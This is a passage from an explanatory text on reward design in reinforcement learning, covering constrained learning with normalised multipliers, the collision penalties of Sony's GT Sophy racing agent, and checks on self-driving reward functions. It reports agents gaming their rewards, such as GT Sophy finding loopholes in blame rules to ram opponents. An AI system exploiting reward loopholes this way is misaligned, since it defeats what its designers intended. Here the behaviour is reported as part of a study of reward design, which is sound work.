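They restricted the cost functions to yes/no functions, like the indicators in the composite reward. The average of such a cost is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so a limit of 0.01 on lava allows it on at most one step in a hundred. With other kinds of cost, it can be hard to know what limit to set. They mention an earlier study of simulated robots in which the researchers first had to train without constraints to see what costs were typical. When checking a limit, the algorithm counts all steps equally, although the agent still learns from discounted costs.

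Yes/no functions also make it easy to require a behaviour instead of forbidding it. To require the agent to look at the marker at least 90% of the time, the engineer limits the time it spends not looking to 10%. The term is still a penalty, so the engineer doesn't have to add a per-step bonus that might encourage the agent to stall.

They also normalised the multipliers. If a rule takes a long time to learn, its multiplier keeps rising, and the policy updates eventually become so large that they destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore give each rule an adjustable number $z_k$ and compute the multipliers as

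$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_0$ belongs to the main reward, whose weight $\lambda_0$ is whatever the rules leave over. All the weights add up to 1. One rule can still dominate, but the total can't grow.

To test this, they gave an agent a rule it could not follow, never touching the ground, and replaced it with a feasible rule after 7.5 million steps. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing, the agent's value estimates broke down and its performance collapsed. With normalisation, training stayed stable. Ramirez and colleagues treat endless growth in a multiplier as a useful sign that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. With normalised multipliers, the engineer would have to look for a weight stuck near 1 instead.

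As a side effect, normalisation can leave the agent with almost no incentive to do the task. If the agent is breaking five rules and $z_k$ has reached 3 for each, while $z_0 = 0$, the main reward has a weight of only $1/(1 + 5e^3)$, or about 1%.

To counter this, Roy and colleagues made success a constraint too. The agent must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes, and this constraint's multiplier rises while the agent falls short of that rate. On its own, this signal is weak early in training, because the agent rarely reaches the goal. They therefore also use the success multiplier as the weight of the main reward whenever that multiplier is larger than $\lambda_0$. The main reward includes the shaping term for getting closer to the goal, so the agent gets useful feedback long before its first success. In the example above, if the success constraint has also reached 3, the weight of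 the main reward rises from about 1% to about 17%.

### From one rule to five

Roy and colleagues first trained each agent with a single rule for 3 million steps. Besides the rules on the marker, lava and energy, they limited time off the ground to 40% and time above a speed limit to 1%. Every agent learned the task and kept its rule. The lava rule slowed the agent down, but the limit on time off the ground hardly did.

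They then imposed all five rules at once and trained for 10 million steps. The agents followed the rules but failed the task entirely. They had learned the do-nothing policy again, even though nobody had set a weight too high. This policy satisfied every constraint, and the agents would have had to break some constraints before they could move towards the goal.

Requiring 99% success fixed this. The agent now had a reason to pass through policies that broke the rules, and by the end of training it reached the goal and followed all five rules. It learned much faster when the success multiplier also weighted the main reward. The full method also worked with a different learning algorithm, TD3.

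The last experiment used a larger map with uneven terrain, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that launch the character into the air. The agent had to follow four rules, including a lava limit of 0.1%, ten times stricter than in the Arena, but the success requirement was only 80%. It met all the requirements, although training took up to 50 million steps.

A single 10-million-step run in the Arena used about a hundredth of the computation of the 343-run grid search and handled two more rules. The comparison leaves out the work of tuning the method itself. Roy and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the multipliers overshot when they were updated very often using data from older versions of the policy. The researchers settled on one update every 2,000 steps in the Arena. On the larger map they updated at every step, with a learning rate 600 times smaller. Their progress checks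 used only ten episodes per run, too few to tell a 99% success rate from 95% in any one check.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further: for robot tasks, it sets the main reward to zero and states the whole task as constraints, so nobody has to tune the weights between objectives by hand. But the robot then has no incentive to do better than the stated levels. Roy and colleagues keep the main reward for this purpose, and it takes over again once the agent has met the constraints.

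### Comparisons with hand-set penalties

Several newer studies compare adaptive weights with fixed ones on tasks closer to applied work than the Arena.

Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan short driving routes on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The score for a scene is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise it is an average of measures such as progress and comfort. They set constraints of 99% compliance for the first three of these and compared the result with fixed weights. These are the results on recorded scenes:

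| Training | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights informed by the model's earlier behaviour | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Adaptive multipliers | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Reinforcement learning with either set of fixed weights made the model worse. The model made more progress along the route but left the road more often, even when staying in the drivable area had a weight of 0.8 out of 1. With adaptive multipliers, it made somewhat less progress but stayed on the road much more.

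However, the informed weights were a single choice rather than the result of a search, so better fixed weights may exist. The constrained model also missed some of its targets. It stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%, but the target for both was 99%. Adding constraints also helped a more conventional algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimisation, raising its score from 0.589 to 0.737.

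The same team trained language models to give short answers to school mathematics problems. Brevity was the main reward, and correctness and two formatting requirements were constraints. With an earlier method for combining several rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 127 tokens (words or parts of words), and 76.8% of the answers were correct. With the constrained method, its answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. The correctness constraint stopped the model from shortening its answers so much that it got more of them wrong.

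Fixed weights work better when they are tuned. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, a four-legged robot trained with a tuned fixed penalty broke the tilt limit only three times in 25,000 simulated steps, but it walked at just 0.3 metres per second. A standard multiplier method, tuned in the same way, was less safe, and the robot tilted by around 20 degrees during training when the limit was about 10.

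The paper's own method, ROGER, adapts the weights differently and gave the best result. It recalculates them at each step from how close the robot is to its limits. With one limit, the weight on walking speed is $1 - (x/\tau)^2$, where $x$ is a cautious estimate of the tilt and $\tau$ is the limit. When $x$ is half the limit, the weight is 0.75, and at the limit it is zero. The robot reached 0.6 metres per second with one violation in 50,000 steps.

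Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison with tuned penalties in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tried 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated navigation and running tasks, with ten random seeds per multiplier, then chose the best multiplier for each of two cost limits per task. They compared these with two ways of updating the multiplier automatically. The study took 2,480 training runs.

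No method was consistently best across tasks, or across limits on the same task. Even after the search, the fixed multiplier could leave the average cost far from the limit. On one navigation task, the average cost was 4.75 against a limit of 25, which is much more cautious than necessary. So the main advantage of automatic updates in this study is that they need far fewer runs. Each run took about 23 processor-core hours, so trying 25 fixed values once each would take about 575, compared with 23 for one run with automatic updates. The best fixed value also depended on the limit, so an engineer who changed the limit would have to choose a new value.

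### Choosing and measuring the limits

Someone still has to choose the limits and write the code that detects each behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a mild preference better, because such a preference may have no clear threshold. They argue that stating a real requirement as a limit makes it easier to hold people to that requirement. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% visibly relaxes the rule, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

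An engineer can't tell how demanding a limit is from its value alone, though. On one task that Spoor and colleagues studied, tightening the cost limit below about 25 greatly reduced the return, while tightening it from 300 to 25 made much less difference. An engineer may have to train at several limits to find this out, which brings back some of the searching.

Yes/no costs also ignore severity. One step at the edge of the lava counts the same as one step in the middle of it. An average can also hide how violations are distributed. A 1% limit allows one episode in a hundred to take place entirely in lava if the other 99 have no violations. In the two-policy example, the optimal solution concentrates all the violations in a tenth of the episodes. Girgis and colleagues define their constraints over whole attempts, which limits how many attempts may contain a violation.

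To account for severity, the engineer can write a separate detector for the worst cases and give it a stricter limit. But very low limits are hard to measure. Suppose the limit allows serious collisions on at most 0.01% of steps. A batch of 2,000 steps from an agent exactly at this limit contains 0.2 collisions on average. Most batches contain none, so the multiplier drifts down, but a single collision puts a batch's rate at five times the limit. Larger batches give better estimates but make the multiplier respond more slowly.

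A policy may also meet its limits in training but not elsewhere. On the synthetic scenes in the driving benchmark, which test whether the model can correct its course, compliance with the drivable area fell from 92.8% to 83.0%. With the best fixed weights, compliance fell less, from 76.5% to 73.1%, but was lower on both sets.

### Violations during training

Multiplier methods usually break a limit during training before they learn to respect it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that they may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial. Breaking the limit doesn't matter for a game character, and an engineer can often train a robot in simulation. If training has to happen on a real machine, a method that reacts before the machine reaches the limit is a better choice. ROGER trained a physical version of the four-legged robot in about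 an hour per trial, and the robot did not fall in any of five trials.

Even late in training, the multiplier may not settle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The usual update adds up past violations, so after a long period over the limit the multiplier stays high for a while even when the agent has improved. The agent becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. Their solution adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier can rise before the cost exceeds the limit. This damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on a standard set of safety tasks.

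The extra terms need their own settings. Spoor and colleagues tested a controller of this type in one common configuration, which leaves out the term for rising costs, and it did not consistently beat the simple update. Results also varied so much between random seeds that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues suggest that engineers might train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Engineers would also have to choose the size of that safety margin by hand, and they can deploy only the policies they have checked against the real limit.

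## A racing agent that had to win without ramming: Gran Turismo Sophy

To limit a behaviour, an engineer needs code that detects it. Motor racing has rules against ramming, but they are vague, and human judges called stewards decide after each incident whether anyone deserves a penalty. Researchers at Sony faced this problem when they trained agents for Gran Turismo, a series of realistic racing games for the PlayStation. They set the reward weights by hand throughout, and similar penalties had very different effects at different stages of the work.

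### Hitting walls

Sony's first published Gran Turismo agent drove alone, so it could hit only walls. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to complete laps as fast as possible. A lap time comes too late to show which actions helped, so they rewarded the distance gained along the track's centre line since the last step. During training, the agent chose its steering and throttle or brake ten times a second.

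With the agents' discount factor of 0.98, a reward five seconds away counts for only 36% of its value. Braking before a corner gives up progress now for progress later, so discounting weakens the incentive to brake, even when braking would prevent a crash. Without a wall penalty, the agents ground along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking.

Fuchs and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty for wall contact. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill to avoid any risk of contact, which is the do-nothing policy again. The version that worked grew with the square of the car's speed $v$, and so with its kinetic energy:

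$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - c_w\, v_t^2 \quad \text{while touching a wall}$$

With $c_w = 0.0005$, the agents beat the fastest lap set by any of more than 28,000 human players in each of the three car and track combinations tested.

Fuchs and colleagues justify the formula by the physics, since the acceleration a car loses when it hits a wall depends on its energy. The arithmetic of the reward gives another reason. Take a car scraping along a wall at 50 metres per second, which gains 5 metres of progress per step, and another scraping along at 5 metres per second, which gains half a metre. A fixed penalty of 2 leaves the fast car with a net reward of +3 and the slow one with −1.5, so it discourages the gentle scrape and permits the violent one. A penalty of $0.004v^2$ subtracts 10 from the fast car's reward and 0.1 from the slow car's, leaving −5 and +0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

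Scaling the penalty with speed also helps an agent that can't yet avoid the wall. If it brakes and hits the wall at half the speed, its penalty is a quarter as large. Under a fixed penalty, braking helps only if it prevents or shortens the contact, and the easiest way to prevent contact altogether is to stop.

Some fixed value between the two failures might still have worked. Fuchs and colleagues do not list the values they tried, and they could not search settings extensively because the game runs only in real time.

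### The terms of the racing reward

Racing against other cars needed more reward terms. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent built to beat the world's best players. They call its reward a "hand-tuned linear combination" and set separate weights for each of the three tracks it raced on.

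Later agents that drive from camera images used closely related rewards. The weights below come from *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), and the formula for steering reversals comes from *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024).

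| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the track | $p_t - p_{t-1}$ | 1 |
| Cutting corners | $-(o_t - o_{t-1})\,\lvert v_t \rvert$ | 10 |
| Touching a barrier | $-(b_t - b_{t-1})\,\lvert v_t \rvert$ | 20 |
| Any contact with another car | −1 during contact | 6 |
| Speed difference in a collision | $-\lvert \Delta v_t \rvert^2$ | 0.5 |
| Gaining on nearby cars | $\sum_i \big[(p_t - p^i_t) - (p_{t-1} - p^i_{t-1})\big]$ | 3 |
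| Change in steering angle | $-\lvert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Rapid steering reversals | $-m_t / \big(1 + e^{-c(\Delta_t - d)}\big)$ | 5 |

Here $p_t$ is the car's position along the centre line and $p^i_t$ is that of opponent $i$. The total time so far with at least three tyres off the track is $o_t$, and the total time so far against a barrier is $b_t$. The steering angle is $\theta_t$. In the last row, $m_t$ is 1 if the agent has just turned the wheel one way and then the other by more than a small threshold, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_t$ is the combined size of the two turns, and the constants $c$ and $d$ make the penalty rise steeply once that size passes about 2 degrees.

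If positions are in metres, one step of contact subtracts 6 from the reward, which cancels 6 metres of progress, the distance a car covers in one step at 216 km/h. Gaining 2 metres on a nearby rival also adds 6. The fixed contact penalty is therefore small enough that an agent could profit from a brief nudge. But if speeds are in metres per second, a hard hit at a speed difference of 10 subtracts a further 50.

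GT Sophy needed the reward term for gaining on other cars because the progress reward alone did not teach it to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect that reward without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues made the term symmetric, so that losing ground subtracts as much as gaining it adds. Otherwise the agent could have earned reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

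GT Sophy's penalties for leaving the track and hitting walls mostly grew with the square of speed. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, cars exceed 300 km/h and squaring would have made the off-course penalty too large, so the researchers made it proportional to speed instead. They also gave no progress reward while the car was off course.

The off-course penalty made the agents faster and kept them within the track limits more often. In solo tests on another track, agents trained without the penalty averaged 115.07 seconds per lap and stayed within the limits on 90% of laps. Agents trained with it averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within the limits on 98%. The penalty apparently helped them learn to drive as well as discouraging short cuts.

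Agents trained with the simpler alternative, a constant penalty per time step, did not learn to complete the track, according to an early draft of the paper that a referee quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*. The step penalty sped up learning on small grids but failed here because an agent can't try every action in every state of a racing circuit, and a constant penalty is the same for a step towards the finish as for a step into the gravel.

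### From timid to aggressive

The collision penalties took the longest to get right. *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), from Sony's research division, Sony AI, reports that the researchers penalised the agent for every collision in the first tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached, and opponents could have learned to exploit this.

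One cause was that the penalty also applied when an opponent drove into the agent. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and drove on alone. This was better than standing still forever because the agent still earned the reward for progress, but it no longer competed with the other cars.

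The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The game reports when cars touch but not who is to blame, and there were too few labelled examples to train a classifier, so they wrote rules by hand, drawing on those examples and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but each time the agent found ways to hit opponents without triggering the penalty.

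Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, in July 2021, the researchers raced their latest agents against Polyphony Digital's experts. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The experts said the event's stewards would throw them out for poor sportsmanship.

One of Nature's referees later remarked that racing etiquette seemed to mean that certain collisions were not allowed. It was hard to specify which ones. Each rule for assigning blame left some collisions unpenalized, and training rewarded the agent for finding any that were useful. Wurman and colleagues report that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the resulting policies seemed to stewards and test drivers.

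### The repair

In the remaining week, the researchers changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them to select the best. The new reward added up three collision penalties:

- A small fixed penalty applied to any contact with another car, whoever was at fault.
- A rear-end penalty applied when the agent hit a car in front, and grew with the square of the difference in speed.
- On the Sarthe track only, an additional fixed penalty applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault. These included rear-ending or sideswiping an opponent on a straight, and most collisions in a curve.

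The any-contact penalty closed the loopholes by penalising every collision. It did not have to be large enough to deter every kind of ramming, because the more selective penalties dealt with the clearest cases. On the Sarthe track, Wurman and colleagues found that simply raising the any-contact penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the third term.

The agent could still avoid the extra penalties by exploiting a loophole in the blame rules, but it would still receive the small one. Ramming would remain worthwhile if the reward for the ground gained exceeded that small penalty, so the protection depends on the penalty's weight.

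At the July event, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best players. The stewards gave the agents two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans one infraction. The humans won by 86 points to 70. In the rematch that October, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52, but on the Sarthe track it again received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to show which side drove more cleanly, but the new agents raced at this level without being disqualified, which the testers had said the earlier agents could not do.

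That week, the researchers changed training settings as well as the reward and picked the best of a new batch of agents, so the three penalties may not explain all of the improvement. A later experiment gives more direct evidence of their effect. Wurman and colleagues retrained the October agent without the any-contact penalty, and then without any collision penalties. Both versions were notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

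### Why the any-contact penalty stopped causing timidity

The repair brought back a penalty that had already failed. Sony AI explains that by then the agent drove better around other cars and trained against better opponents. Both changes reduced how often it would incur the penalty while racing normally.

Suppose an overtaking attempt brings an extra reward of 10, and a contact subtracts 30. An agent that touches the other car in half its attempts incurs an average penalty of 15 per attempt, which is more than the reward, so it does better to stay behind. If it improves until it touches the other car in only 5% of attempts, the average penalty falls to 1.5 and overtaking becomes worthwhile. The same penalty weight then discourages only careless overtaking, rather than all overtaking.

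Some of the risk comes from the other driver. If opponents swerve into the agent in 40% of attempts whatever it does, even a perfect driver loses 12 on average for a gain of 10, and should keep its distance. The effect of a penalty weight of 30 therefore depends on the learner's skill and the behaviour of the cars around it. A weight that works for an early agent may have to change as the agent improves, and one that failed early on may be worth trying again.

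GT Sophy's skill improved partly because it received better information. At first it sensed opponents through up to two dozen virtual rays, each giving the distance to the nearest car in its path. Cars could fall between the rays, and the agent could not tell from a distance reading whether the car ahead was slowing down. A penalty for rear-ending that car would have punished the agent for a collision it could not predict.

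The researchers next tried dividing the area around the car into a grid and recording the speed and position of the nearest opponent in each cell. This left out any second car in a cell, and the agent's output could jump when a car crossed from one cell to another. They finally used two lists of opponents, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, with each car's position, velocity and acceleration. The lists normally covered 60 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. Larger neural networks and a better learning algorithm also helped.

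Wurman and colleagues also trained the agent in more varied situations. They started it alone or close to one, two, three or seven opponents, and built scenarios for skills that it would rarely practise in a normal race. This probably helped with timidity too, because an agent that avoids other cars gets little practice at driving near them without being penalised.

Sony AI illustrates the result with the October agent's predictions of future reward. With an opponent alongside on a straight, the agent preferred to drive straight, even when the researchers moved it closer to the other car. The predicted reward dropped sharply only for steering towards the opponent.

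### Training against the wrong opponents

To test the effect of the opponents used in training, Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups. The agents then raced on the Sarthe track in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. A score of 19.5 would be a tie.

| Training opponents | Result against GT Sophy |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best scores and fewest questionable collisions |
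| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling scores, many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Few points, because the agents avoided other cars |

The built-in drivers behaved too much alike to prepare the agents for other opponents. Agents trained against the accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they avoided other cars, which Sony AI describes as a kind of "learned helplessness". Changing only the opponents could therefore make agents too aggressive or too timid, the same two failures that the researchers had seen when they changed the penalties.

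The test probably favoured the mixed group somewhat. GT Sophy had trained against that mixture and drove similarly to some of the opponents in it, so the other agents faced a less familiar rival. Sony AI counted collisions that the agents may have caused, which is only a rough guide to what stewards would penalise. But the mixed group did better on both measures, so its better scores did not come from rougher driving.

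Training the agent only against copies of itself, a common method for games such as Go, was not enough either. Wurman and colleagues point out that a human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent is following closely and has never encountered such early braking, it hits the human's car and gets the penalty. In Go, by contrast, a player's poor move does not penalise the opponent.

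### What the weights could not settle

Even the improved reward did not produce a reliable racer on its own. During training, the policy kept getting slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another, so the researchers saved thousands of versions. They filtered these by lap time, collisions and time off course, then put the remaining versions through skill tests and a tournament. A committee reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the final candidates. These evaluations let the researchers judge sportsmanship directly, which the reward could only approximate.

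A referee for Nature objected to how much human guidance this involved, from designing the reward to choosing the final policy. The researchers replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had specified sportsmanship precisely, and that other systems would also need it if they had to respect social norms.

At the start of the Sarthe race, all eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of turns, and with humans in the field the cars always bumped each other a fair amount. The researchers tried many variations of the reward to find an agent that test drivers would accept at the start and that did not give up too many places. For the October race, they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first turns and fell to last place, but it recovered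 to win.

### Later versions

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a paper on having language models write rewards, lists the reward terms of a more recent GT Sophy. In this version, Sony again penalises the agent for collisions it is judged to have caused, while keeping the penalty for any collision. The at-fault penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity. Off-course time now starts when one tyre leaves the track, instead of three as in the 2021 version.

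Lee and colleagues trained an agent to drive from camera images, and its results show that perception affects collisions. Starting last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers on the Sarthe track, it beat most of a human champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. A version of GT Sophy that received exact positions had less contact than the camera-based agent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GT Sophy's precise perception, which helped it avoid collisions at the first corner, where most of them occur.

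They also used policy selection, as well as the reward, to encourage sportsmanship. From each training run, they chose the saved policy with the largest winning margin among those whose collision time was below the human champion's worst, which works like a constraint applied after training. However, the agent trained and raced only against built-in drivers, and Sony's earlier comparison gives reason to doubt that it would drive as cleanly against people.

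GT Sophy is now a regular part of Gran Turismo 7. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), it first appeared in the game in February 2023, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025. It can now drive well over 500 cars. Its aim has also changed, because most players want a race they have some chance of winning, and a policy that beats champions would rarely give them one.

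Sony AI writes that the reward, which has eight components, took years of repeated design and experimentation. The company also describes a way to change GT Sophy's driving style without retraining it with new reward weights. A planning program adjusts the trained policy's actions during driving, for example to make it more conservative or keep it on course. This method needs as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for one that continues reinforcement learning from the existing policy.

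## Self-driving research: how many crashes a reward function accepts

Sony's researchers struggled to define which collisions to penalise. On public roads almost every collision is unacceptable, so the harder question is how large the penalty should be. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, showed how to check the size of a penalty without training an agent. The team, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving.

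"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" closely examines ten of the papers it surveys. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the researchers asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. The researchers then applied eight "sanity checks", which are questions a designer can ask about a reward function regardless of which algorithm will learn from it.

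### Terms that prescribe a way of driving

One check is for hidden shaping. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should measure outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. A designer who wants to add guidance should keep it separate from the true reward and use a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping terms. Eight of those 13 were among the papers examined closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

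Most of these terms were driving tips: stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, avoid changing lanes, keep away from other vehicles. The advice is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. One racing agent's developers said it didn't take the best path around the track, partly because their reward kept it near the centre.

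Some legitimate reward terms also conflict with safety. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But people do want to save fuel, so the penalty has a correct weight, and at that weight it would be negligible in an emergency. By contrast, nobody wants lane-centring for its own sake, so an agent may improve at it while becoming a worse driver overall.

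Two more checks are for missing terms and redundant terms. Leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If a reward covers progress but not passenger comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving papers whose rewards have no comfort term.

Redundant terms count the same outcome twice. If a reward has both a collision penalty and a repair cost, both penalise damage to the car, so the designer can't read the total weight on damage from either one. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has one reward for the distance gained along the lane at each step and another for speed. On a clear road these are nearly the same quantity, since the distance gained in a step is the speed multiplied by the step's duration.

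### When a crash scores higher than a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive numerically, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car, then calculated the undiscounted return of both under nine of the ten reward functions. They left out the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in that paper's task. Where a paper didn't give a detail they needed, they assumed a value, such as a route length of 1 km, which they used often.

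Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. Six of the nine are shown here, including the two that ranked the drives correctly:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
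| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. (For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71. The figure in the table follows from its formula and agrees with its final result.)

In the 2017 reward, each metre of progress adds 1, while total collision damage subtracts only 0.00002. Leaving the lane in the crash subtracts another 2, so the whole accident cancels the reward for about two metres of driving. The 2020 reward has a larger collision penalty of 50, but it also penalises any difference from the desired speed, and a parked car incurs that penalty until time runs out. Even if the collision penalty were raised to 1,000, crashing would still score higher than staying parked.

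### From a penalty weight to kilometres per crash

A reward function can pass this test and still favour a car that crashes on every third trip. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

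$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

This is the *indifference point*. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{idle})}$$

If a full trip has length $L$, each crash comes with $p/(1-p)$ full trips and one half trip, so the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

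With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a 10 km trip and a crash penalty of 8, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0, and a crash halfway 5 − 8 = −3. Driving and staying parked score equally when $p/(1-p) = 3/10 = 0.3$, which corresponds to one crash every (0.3 + 0.5) × 10 = 8 km. A car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked.

It is no coincidence that the penalty was also 8. With a reward of $a$ per kilometre and a crash penalty of $C$, the number of successful trips per crash is $C/(aL) - 0.5$. Adding the half trip and multiplying by $L$ leaves

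$$\text{accepted distance per crash} = \frac{C}{a}$$

A car that receives a reward of $a$ per kilometre offsets a crash penalty of $C$ by driving $C/a$ kilometres. If it drives further than that between crashes, its net reward is positive, regardless of the length of the trip.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for human drivers of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco, where driving is harder. With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the formula gives a crash penalty of 24,800 points for the San Francisco standard, which is 2,480 times the reward for a successful 10 km trip.

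The two reward functions that ranked the parked car above the crash fall far short of this. The one for crossing an intersection accepts a crash every 0.11 km, and the one for driving through a crowd accepts a crash every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by taking the rate for that age group, which has the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplying it by 37 to allow for alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for crowds, accepts 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

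One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They also call the human figures very rough. But even if the estimate for drunk teenagers were off by a factor of ten, the gap would still be at least 200-fold.

The accepted distance also depends on terms unrelated to collisions. The reward for driving through a crowd gives nothing for arriving, so driving is worthwhile only because a parked car loses 0.1 every tenth of a second, for an assumed 120 seconds. If it lost reward for 240 seconds instead, the accepted distance would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km with the same collision penalty.

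Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers would not have to choose weights between different units. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 to a passenger (an invented figure), the penalty for a crash that killed one person would equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres. A penalty that looks far too large next to the reward for a single trip may therefore be about right.

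However, expressing the terms in money does not determine how to define each one. If a reward is proportional to progress, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second.

### Why designers keep the penalty small

One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it would teach the agent to do nothing, since a beginner crashes constantly. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) faced the same trade-off when they set five reward weights for a motorway car by trial and error. They warn that too small a weight on keeping to the desired speed could leave the car stationary.

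Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value during training. *CORAL* (2026) and *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) both change reward weights during training.

Under the formula for accepted distance, the penalty can grow as the agent improves, as long as it stays below the points the agent earns between crashes. At 1 point per kilometre, an agent that crashes every 2 km does better to stay parked once the penalty exceeds 2, while one that crashes every 1,000 km still gains by driving if the penalty is below 1,000. If the agent stops improving at 25 km per crash, a penalty of 24,800 will make it park, which is the right decision for a car that crashes that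 often.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, keep the penalty small throughout. Their agent earns 1 point for each percent of its route it completes, up to 100. A collision ends the episode and subtracts only 1 point, so that an agent early in training still gains by setting off. A crash halfway therefore returns 49 points, compared with 0 for staying parked, so this reward fails the ordering test.

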